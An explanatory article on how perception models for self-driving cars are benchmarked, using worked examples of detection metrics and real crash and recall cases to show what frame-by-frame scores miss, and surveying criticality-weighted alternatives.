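# How to Evaluate Perception Models for Driving and Other Physical Tasks

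## What do classification and detection benchmarks measure?

A perception model turns readings from cameras, lidar and radar into a description of the surroundings that a vehicle or robot can act on. For a self-driving car, that description is usually a list of objects, each with a position, size and speed. Researchers grade these models on benchmarks, which consist of recorded sensor data, human annotators' descriptions of the same scenes (the ground truth), and a formula that scores the differences between the model's output and the ground truth.

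These scores are convenient, and most comparisons between perception models use them. But a perception error matters on the road only if it affects what the car does next, so it helps to start with how a car uses the model's output.

### From sensors to steering

Self-driving cars typically carry several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used driving dataset, describes these trade-offs. Cameras capture colour and edges, which help identify objects, but judging distance from an image is hard. Lidar uses laser pulses to locate objects accurately in three dimensions, but its points are sparse and its range is typically 50 to 150 m. Radar reaches 200 to 300 m and measures velocity directly, but its returns are even sparser than lidar's and it locates objects less precisely.

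In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) describe a small but complete driving system they built in CARLA, a driving simulator. At every timestep, a detector takes in the lidar points and returns a box for each road user it has found. A tracker then links each box to the box for the same object in earlier frames. It estimates the object's speed by dividing the distance the box's centre has moved since the previous timestep by the time elapsed. The planner takes the tracked objects and the route, and returns a series of waypoints for the car to follow. A controller converts the waypoints into steering and throttle.

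Errors can grow as they move down this chain. If the system takes 20 readings a second and the box around a stationary car jumps by 10 cm from one reading to the next, the tracker will report that the car is moving at 2 m/s.

Many systems add a prediction stage between the tracker and the planner to forecast where other road users will go over the next few seconds. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes these forecasts as the primary inputs to motion planning. In its forecasting dataset, a model is given five seconds of each object's movement and must predict the next six.

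Commercial systems do not always divide so neatly into stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, semantic information and embeddings (numerical summaries that later components can use). A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows these outputs feeding a decoder that generates both driving actions and predictions about other road users. Waymo has also published EMMA, a research model that produces planned trajectories, objects and road layout directly from camera data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo's researchers saw obstacles to deploying it. All of these designs still output objects explicitly, and objects are what most perception benchmarks grade.

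### From image labels to boxes

The simplest vision benchmarks test image classification, in which a model names what is in a picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the best-known contest of this type, in which each image has one correct label out of 1,000 categories. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so a model may make five guesses and is counted as right if any of them matches the label. Its error rate is the share of images on which all five guesses are wrong.

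This rule counts every mistake equally. The organisers tried an alternative that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship, but dropped it because it ranked the contestants in the same order as the simpler measures.

A planner needs more than the label "pedestrian". It needs the person's position to determine whether they are in the car's path, and an object's dimensions to calculate how much room is left beside it. Heading and velocity indicate where the object will be in a second or two. The perception system must also match each pedestrian from one frame to the next, because otherwise the planner has no motion to extrapolate.

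Driving datasets therefore come with three-dimensional boxes, and three of them appear throughout the research on this subject:

- nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with boxes drawn twice a second. Its detection benchmark scores ten classes of object, and new work still relies on it: *OmniScene* (2025), for instance, calls it a standard benchmark for perception, prediction and planning.
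- The Waymo Open Dataset, which Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Its labels come ten times a second and cover objects within 75 m.
- Argoverse 2 has 1,000 annotated sequences of 15 seconds from six US cities. It evaluates 26 categories, including strollers and wheelchairs, and about 14% of its boxes lie beyond 75 m, compared with less than 1% in the other two.

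### Counting hits and misses

A detector can report an object that is not there (a false positive) or fail to report one that is (a false negative). Precision and recall summarise these errors. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reported.

Computing either ratio requires a rule for deciding when a reported box and a real one refer to the same object. The traditional rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

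The ImageNet detection contest, following the earlier PASCAL VOC benchmark, applies the rule to boxes in order of the confidence score the detector gives each one, starting with the highest. The scoring program matches each box to the real object it overlaps most among those not yet matched, as long as the IoU reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. A box with no match is a false positive, so a second box around the same car counts as an error even if it fits perfectly.

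Suppose that a test set contains four cars, and a detector returns five boxes:

| Box, by confidence | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Matches car A | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Matches car B | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | Second box on car A | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Matches car C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | Nothing there | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

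The detector never finds car D. Further down the table, it accepts less confident boxes, so it finds more cars but also makes more mistakes, which is the usual trade-off. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. By a common convention, the precision at each level of recall is the best precision at that level or any higher one. Here that is 1.00 for the first half of the recall range, 0.75 for the next quarter and zero for the last quarter, which the detector never reaches. The area is 0.50 + 0.19 + 0, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes.

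AP summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a car has to drive with one. Schreier and colleagues discarded every box with a confidence below 0.3 and passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. The detector in the table has an AP of 0.69 whichever threshold is used, but it would keep the phantom object in the last row at a threshold of 0.3 and discard it at 0.5.

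### When does a box count as a match?

The matching rule affects the results, and even benchmarks that use IoU differ in strictness. PASCAL VOC used a single threshold of 0.5, while MS COCO, a later image benchmark, averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, as the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains. On the Waymo data, Sun and colleagues required an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians.

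A fixed IoU threshold is much harder to meet for small objects. For their baseline detector, Sun and colleagues used typical box lengths of 4.73 m for a vehicle and 0.9 m for a pedestrian. If a detector placed boxes of these sizes 0.6 m too far forward but got everything else right, the vehicle's IoU would be 0.77, which passes, while the pedestrian's would be 0.20, which fails. The scoring program would then record both a false positive and a false negative for a pedestrian the detector had detected.

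nuScenes handles this differently. It ignores overlap and measures the distance on the ground between the centres of the two boxes. It computes AP four times, accepting matches within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and averages the results. The pedestrian and the vehicle in the example would now get the same treatment, failing the strictest test and passing the other three.

Caesar and colleagues chose to match detections by centre distance partly to make camera-based detectors comparable with lidar-based ones, since distance estimates from cameras tend to be inaccurate. With IoU matching, camera-based detectors scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked. With centre distance, a camera-based detector called MonoDIS scored higher than both lidar detectors on bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser points. The ranking of detectors on the same data can therefore change with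 the matching rule.

Under the looser rule, a detector can place a car in the wrong lane and still get credit for finding it in one of the four AP calculations, because that calculation allows an error of up to four metres, which is more than the width of a typical traffic lane.

### The nuScenes Detection Score

Because centre distance says nothing about a box's size or direction, nuScenes measures those separately. For every reported box within 2 m of its real counterpart, it computes five errors:

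- translation, the distance between the centres in metres;
- scale, which is 1 minus the IoU after lining up the two boxes;
- orientation, the difference in heading in radians;
- velocity, in metres per second;
- attributes, the share of wrong answers to questions such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines the averages of these errors with mAP:

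NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × mean of (1 − min(1, error)) over the five errors

The "min" caps each error at 1, so no term can fall below zero. For a detector with an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, the five terms are 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. Their mean is 0.72, and the NDS is 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66.

The additional terms can distinguish detectors with similar mAP. In the results that Caesar and colleagues published, MonoDIS and a lidar detector called PointPillars had almost identical mAP, at 30.4% and 30.5%, but their NDS was 38.4% and 45.3%. Under the NDS formula, velocity error accounts for nearly the whole gap. PointPillars was off by 0.32 m/s on average and MonoDIS, which used single camera images, by 1.55 m/s. The benchmark lets a detector use up to half a second of past data, which helps it estimate velocity. Giving PointPillars ten lidar sweeps instead of one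 reduced its velocity error on the validation data from 1.21 to 0.30 m/s.

The formula also weights different kinds of error fairly arbitrarily. An extra 0.1 m of position error lowers the score as much as an extra 0.1 m/s of velocity error or 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of heading error. Because of the cap, MonoDIS would have received the same NDS if its velocity error had been 15 m/s.

Waymo's benchmark makes a narrower adjustment, giving a correct detection less credit the further its heading is from the truth. For the baseline detector of Sun and colleagues, this lowered the vehicle score only slightly, from 63.3 to 62.8. The pedestrian score fell from 62.1 to 50.2 because the detector found many people but estimated their headings poorly.

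### What the scores leave out

None of these formulas accounts for whether an object matters for driving. Consider a frame with 20 vehicles, the average in nuScenes. One is parked 50 m away in another lane, and another is 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle (the one whose perception is under test) in the same lane. Missing either one reduces recall in that frame from 1.00 to 0.95. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle would cover those 10 m in about 0.7 seconds.

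Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, tested whether NDS depends on which vehicles a detector misses. They deleted five vehicles from the ground truth for each nuScenes scene, choosing distant vehicles in some trials and nearby ones in others. NDS was roughly the same in both cases, and it also barely changed when they selected the vehicles by speed. They point out that false positives have the same problem, since a detector that always reports a phantom object directly in front of the car gets about the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 m behind.

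Benchmarks take some account of distance. They generally ignore objects beyond a certain range, and the nuScenes settings in d3d, an open-source library for driving datasets, put the limit at 50 m for cars, 40 m for pedestrians and 30 m for traffic cones. Sun and colleagues also break their results down by range. Their baseline had an overall AP of 63.3 for vehicles, but 82.3 for those within 30 m and 35.7 for those beyond 50 m. Distance is a crude guide to danger, though, because a parked car and a braking one can be equally far away. Researchers have since proposed weighting errors by criticality, meaning how much they matter to the ego vehicle's safety.

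Averaging over classes also hides differences between models. PointPillars and MonoDIS had matching mAP, but PointPillars was much better on cars, with an AP of 68.4% against 47.8% for MonoDIS. It could hardly detect bicycles, with an AP of 1.1% against 24.5%.

Continuity is missing from detection scores as well. The datasets treat it as a separate task, tracking, with its own metrics.

### Why these scores became standard

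The benchmarks above are open-loop, meaning that they score the model on recorded data that its outputs cannot change. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's outputs control the vehicle and so determine what its sensors record next. If the model misses a car and the vehicle fails to brake, the following frames show the consequences.

One reason to prefer open-loop tests is that they take much less computing time. Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics processor to test a single detector in closed loop, over 36 simulated routes of about 1.5 km. Computing the open-loop metrics took about four minutes. For all 16 detectors in their study, that comes to 48 days of processor time in closed loop and roughly an hour in open loop. Both mAP and NDS also correlated strongly with driving performance in the simulator.

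Recorded datasets also make evaluation repeatable. Every model is tested on the same frames from real sensors, and another laboratory can check the result years later. Philion and colleagues note that no two drives on real roads present the same situations, and that failures tend to come from rare events, so a reliable estimate from road testing requires an enormous number of miles. A simulator can repeat the same situations, but its estimates of real-world performance may be biased.

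Open-loop detection scores also do not depend on a particular planner. A closed-loop result describes a detector and a planner together, and a different planner might rely on different cues, a limitation that Schreier and colleagues acknowledge in their experiments. Planner-independent scores are useful when developers expect to replace the planner, or when the car needs perception for something other than choosing a path. Philion and colleagues, who argue for judging detectors by their effect on planning, give the example of a robotaxi. People standing on the pavement may not affect its trajectory, but it still has to detect them accurately because one of them may be its passenger.

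## What goes wrong on the road that single-image tests miss?

Detection benchmarks score each frame separately and then average the results. The average is the same whatever order the errors occur in, even though the order can determine whether a car has time to react. It also doesn't measure what the tracker, the prediction stage and the planner do with a wrong output.

The failures that slip through fall into six groups:

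| Mechanism | Why a frame-by-frame score misses it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that persist | Ten misses in a row cost the same as ten scattered ones | Cruise, 2023: software tracked a pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds before impact |
| Unstable labels and tracks | The score does not compare a label with the one before it | Uber, 2018: a pedestrian's label kept changing |
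| Wrong velocity | mAP ignores speed, and NDS averages speed errors over many objects | Uber, 2018: software treated a walking pedestrian as stationary |
| Scenes outside the training data | Test frames usually resemble the training frames | Zoox, 2026: heavy smoke (probable) |
| Objects seen but misjudged in context | The score covers each object, not what the objects mean together | Waymo, 2025: stopped school buses |
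| Errors that change what the vehicle sees next | Recorded frames stay the same whatever the model outputs | Cruise, 2023: the car drove on with a pedestrian underneath |

The groups overlap, and both of the crashes in the table involved several mechanisms at once.

Crash investigations give the most detail, but they are few. Most other public evidence comes from recalls. A US manufacturer that recalls a product must file a "Part 573" report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Manufacturers write these reports themselves and often describe only what the vehicle did. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), for example, the robotaxi company Zoox described the defect as vehicles crossing the lane line unnecessarily near intersections. A car might do that because it misjudged where the line was or because it chose a bad path. The form has a field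 for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox left it blank in the three 2026 filings discussed below.

### Ten missed frames in a row

Suppose two detectors each process ten frames a second, and over ten seconds each misses a pedestrian in 10 of the 100 frames. Detector A's misses are scattered, while detector B's all fall within a single second. Both have 90% recall, and if their false positives and confidence scores also match, they have the same average precision.

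At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car travels 1.5 m during each of detector A's misses and 15 m during detector B's one-second gap. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 16 m to stop from that speed, so it travels nearly as far during the gap as it does while braking. Any delay in processing the sensor data adds to the distance the car travels before it stops.

A tracker can bridge short gaps by assuming the pedestrian keeps moving as before. If she was walking at 1.5 m/s, she moves only 15 cm during one missed frame, so the assumption does little harm even if it is wrong. During a one-second gap she moves 1.5 m, enough to take her from the kerb into the car's lane.

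The harm from the gaps therefore depends on the tracker, and scattered misses can be worse if the tracker drops objects quickly. Suppose that it discards an object after a single missed frame and, like the tracker that Schreier and colleagues used, passes an object to the planner only after it has been detected in four consecutive frames. Each isolated miss then hides the pedestrian from the planner for four frames, the missed one and the three after it. If the misses are far enough apart, she is hidden for 40 of the 100 frames with detector A, compared with 13 with detector B. To compare the two detectors, a tester needs to know how long the gaps are and how long a gap the tracker can bridge.

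The annotations may also be too sparse to show the gaps. Ten seconds of nuScenes data contain only 20 labelled frames. Detector B would miss the pedestrian in two of them, and detector A would miss her in two on average.

### Changing labels: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to work out how the software had classified her and where it expected her to go:

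| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
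| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash and kept tracking her until impact, but it never labelled her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road.

The software used an object's label to predict where it was going. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the SUV's path. The software also used an object's earlier positions, but stopped using them whenever the label changed, so each new label removed the evidence that she was moving. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to use her recent positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or cyclist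 would.

A detection benchmark would have caught part of this failure. Benchmarks score each class separately, so a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle counts as a missed pedestrian and a false bicycle. But the penalty is the same whether the wrong label stays constant or keeps changing, and Uber's software dropped the tracking history only when the label changed. At the nuScenes labelling rate, the 1.1 seconds in which the pedestrian's label kept switching would have contained two or three scored frames.

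Other parts of the system made the outcome worse. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber told investigators that it had added this pause because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software still could not avoid the collision within those limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

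These two faults had different effects. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 48 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, with braking that increased at 5 m/s³ to a maximum of 7 m/s². The software could therefore have avoided the crash if it had predicted her path by then. When it recognised the emergency, it had less than the 1.4 seconds needed just to reach maximum braking, so it could only have reduced the impact speed. The one-second pause and the rule against braking only to soften a collision prevented it from doing so.

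The NTSB also found problems beyond the software. The operator had been looking down, with a television programme streaming on her phone, and the agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second pause. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it identified the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, and because the newer version included other changes, the result does not show how much of the improvement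 came from keeping the earlier positions.

### Wrong estimates of motion

The Tempe software predicted at several moments that a walking person would stay where she was. Smaller velocity errors also matter because the resulting position error grows the further ahead the system predicts. MonoDIS had an average velocity error of 1.55 m/s on nuScenes. With an error that large, a forecast that assumes constant velocity will be off by about 4.7 m after three seconds, more than a lane's width.

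Two recalls concern wrong predictions of how other vehicles will move. In April 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled software on 300 vehicles because it could mispredict articulated buses and tractor-trailers, according to *Ads software error may cause crash*. These vehicles bend in the middle, so one box with a single heading describes them poorly during a turn. In 2025, Zoox recalled software that could predict wrongly when another vehicle approached slowly from the side and then stopped, according to *Recall 25E029000*.

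Both notices describe wrong predictions, but the measurements behind them may have been correct. A prediction model can predict a bus's motion incorrectly even if the detector measures its position, size and speed correctly. A velocity benchmark would reveal the fault only if the detector had measured the motion incorrectly.

### A misread collision: San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 6 m. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and another from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines into one.

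The pedestrian entered the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, and the car kept accelerating. She left its lane but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the paths the software had predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not detect this because it was not checking whether other road users might hit each other.

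The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the second impact. The robotaxi's software dropped her track 0.9 seconds later, and from then on it classified and tracked her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the second impact. Between dropping her track and that last correct label, the robotaxi travelled for 1.7 seconds and covered about 14 m, close to the blind distance in the worked example.

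The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 6.6 m ahead of it. Exponent's analysis found that immediate braking would have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command half a second later, in response to what its software registered only as occupied space. It had barely slowed when it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

Cruise described this collision as unavoidable. It also reported Exponent's finding that the software accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her. That finding is compatible with Koopman's timeline, because the tracking failed afterwards. Cruise's description is harder to reconcile with Exponent's braking analysis, unless "unavoidable" means only that the car could not have stopped in time once its software had reacted.

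The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, whereas a frontal collision with a pedestrian would have called for an emergency stop. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again about a twentieth of a second later, before remote staff had connected to it. It dragged the pedestrian at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) until the software detected abnormal wheel slip, caused by her body, and stopped the car.

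Perception and planning both contributed to this second stage. The car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, making her harder to locate. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The planning software could start pulling over without waiting for a person to check the scene. A map error also contributed, because it kept the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane.

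The robotaxi's own movement created the scene it then had to interpret, so reproducing this sequence would take a closed-loop test.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that when the agency closed its investigation, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its automated driving software was on public roads. Cruise is therefore still the only source for the claim about the update.

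People close to a vehicle can be a problem for other systems too. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox reported that below 0.5 m/s its vehicle might not detect a person lying at certain positions right beside it. Zoox identified a detection failure as the cause, which most filings do not do.

### Smoke and floodwater

Benchmarks based on bounding boxes don't measure whether a model detects hazards that aren't labeled with boxes, such as smoke and water. None of the ten classes in the nuScenes detection benchmark covers either, so a detector can score perfectly while missing both.

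On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that was hiding an active fire scene. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 vehicles, Zoox wrote that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. NHTSA's own notice (2026) described the defect as a possible failure to detect smoke.

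This is the clearest perception failure among the 2026 cases, but Zoox has not said publicly what made the car brake after it entered the scene, or whether the software had registered any smoke before that. It is also unclear whether the training data lacked smoke. Zoox described its update as improving an "existing capability" to detect smoke, so the software could already detect some smoke. The difficulty may have been the density of the smoke or the combination of smoke and emergency vehicles, which tests cover only if developers deliberately include them.

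Zoox reported that it had found no other event of this kind. A failure that rare barely changes an average score, though it may recur as fleets grow. Shortly before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

In Waymo's flooding recall, by contrast, the car did detect the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Transport Topics places the incident in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, a vehicle that detects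 such water "may slow but not stop".

The fault could lie in planning or in perception. The software seems to have had the relevant information and responded wrongly, which suggests a planning fault, but the word "potentially" makes that less certain. Cameras and lidar observe the surface of the water, and the planner needs the depth. If the perception system reported only a small chance that the water was too deep, slowing down might have been a reasonable response to a bad estimate. Waymo's filing includes neither a depth estimate nor a confidence level.

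Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. We can't tell from this first remedy either whether the weakness lies in perception or planning, because keeping cars away from flooded roads works in both cases.

### Construction zones and school buses

A detector can also find every object in a scene while the whole system misses what those objects mean. A row of traffic cones may mark a closed lane, but nuScenes scores each cone separately and only out to 30 m, which a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers in about a second.

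NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. These events were one of two groups of incidents that led Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways. Waymo stated that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. This suggests a perception problem, but the software could have either missed the signs or detected them and failed to interpret them. Because the closures were planned, better map information might also have prevented these events.

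On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo gave two possible explanations, joined by "and/or": the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which would be a planning fault, or it failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception fault. Waymo did not say which applied to which car. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributed the incidents only to failed recognition, a more definite claim than Waymo's. Waymo's update changed both recognition and priorities, so the cause can't be inferred from the fix either.

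Waymo's handling of school buses is a better-documented example of a system that recognised an object but misjudged the situation. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars had stopped or begun stopping for a bus and then driven on too early. Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With that method, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

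Waymo attributes the fault to prediction and to the planner's priorities. An accurate box around the bus earns a detector full marks whether or not the stop arm is out, and a better box would not have helped here. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025.

In 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had identified in its original investigation happened after the update was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the original investigation had documented cases in Atlanta and Austin.

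A later incident had a different immediate cause from the one given in the recall. According to NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent its remote assistance centre a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The immediate error was human, but the software had requested help with something its cameras were meant to detect. This incident cannot explain all the others, and NHTSA's query is partly intended to find the causes of the incidents after the update.

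## How can a metric count dangerous errors more heavily?

Standard detection scores don't depend on whether a missed object is in the ego vehicle's way. Researchers have tried to correct this by weighting each object or error by how far away the object is, how fast the gap is closing, and which part of the object the predicted box leaves uncovered. The weights are computed from only the annotations and the detector's output, so they are nearly as quick and repeatable to compute as mAP. However, someone has to decide in advance what makes an error dangerous, which isn't necessary with the planner-based metric of Philion and colleagues.

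### Distance and time to collision

Distance is the easiest weight to compute, but it leaves out motion. Time to collision (TTC) includes motion by dividing the gap between two road users by the speed at which they are closing it. If the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s and a car 30 m ahead has stopped, the TTC is 2 seconds. If the other car is moving at 10 m/s in the same direction, the TTC is 6 seconds.

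TTC is calculated as if everyone keeps the same course and speed, so it can miss a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in DeepAccident, a simulated dataset built around crashes. The paper labelled about 5.5 million objects in the dataset as critical or not. Nearly every object that TTC flagged was critical (precision 0.99), but TTC flagged only 8% of all critical objects and 3% of critical pedestrians.

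Those figures depend heavily on the labels. There is no standard definition of a critical object, so the team created its own, based partly on where an object could go. For pedestrians, that includes any direction they might turn. A measure based on a constant course was bound to conflict with those labels.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, combined distance and motion in their Object Criticality Model. It computes three values for each object, assuming constant velocities:

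- d, its current distance from the ego vehicle;
- r, the distance at which it will pass closest to the ego vehicle;
- t, the time until that closest pass.

Each value x becomes a score between 0 and 1 through the same curve, max(0, 1 − (x/Z)²), where Z is a cutoff that the tester chooses. The object's weight is then

weight = 1 − (1 − score for d) × (1 − score for r) × (1 − score for t)

With cutoffs of 20 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, a car 25 m away that will pass 10 m from the ego vehicle in 4 seconds gets scores of 0, 0.75 and 0.75, and a weight of 0.94. A later paper, *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), describes the combination as linear, but the original formula subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1, so a single score of 1 gives the object full weight.

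This rule can be oddly sensitive to the speed of a car directly ahead. If the gap is closing, however slowly, the predicted closest pass is 0 m and the car gets a weight of 1. If the gap is constant or growing, the model sets the scores for r and t to zero, so only distance affects the weight. With the cutoffs above, a car 25 m ahead on a motorway would go from a weight of 0 to 1 if it slowed from just above the ego vehicle's speed to just below it.

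Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights to redefine precision and recall. Weighted recall divides the total weight of the detected objects, computed from the detector's own estimates, by the total true weight of all real objects. Weighted precision divides the total true weight of the detected objects by the total estimated weight of everything reported. A detector that finds an approaching car but reports it as stationary may therefore lose some recall. But an exaggerated weight can make up for a missed object in weighted recall. If two objects each have a true weight of 0.5 and the detector misses one but gives the other a weight of 1, weighted recall is still perfect, and only weighted precision falls.

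They tested nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, with 1,500 combinations of cutoffs. When a match required the box to be within 0.5 m, the weighted score ranked the detectors differently from ordinary AP for 567 combinations. With a 4 m limit, the rankings differed for 1,425. Many of these changes involved detectors that were almost tied. In one 4 m example, the detector with the best AP led the runner-up by 0.889 to 0.886 but trailed it by 0.926 to 0.929 on the weighted score. The choice of weights can therefore change which detector ranks first, but without driving results the experiment can't show which detector is safer.

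### Does the box cover the near side?

The Object Criticality Model weights whole objects, but the direction of a box's error can matter just as much. Suppose a van is 4.5 m long and its rear is 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle. One detector places the box 1 m too close and another 1 m too far away. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.64 and a centre error of 1 m, so they score the same on standard metrics. But the second box marks the metre of road under the van's rear as free.

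In *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021), Deng, Qi and colleagues at Waymo and Google addressed this with Support Distance Error, which compares the distances from the ego vehicle to the predicted and real objects, both lengthwise and sideways. They found that using boxes limits accuracy by this measure, because boxes describe an object's shape only coarsely. Estimating each object's contour gave consistently better results.

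In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) proposed a metric for ordinary boxes called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). It is based on the requirement that, from the ego vehicle's viewpoint, the predicted box must completely cover the real one and be no further away. They reasoned that a planner given such a box should act at least as cautiously as it would with the correct one.

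Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give the current version, which multiplies two numbers. One is the share of the real object's outline, as projected onto a camera image, that the predicted outline covers. The other compares the distances to three points on the side facing the ego vehicle: the closest point and the visible left and right corners. For each point it takes the true distance divided by the predicted distance, with a maximum of 1, and then the geometric mean of the three. (The paper prints "max" where its explanation requires "min"; with "max", a box that is too far away would lose nothing.)

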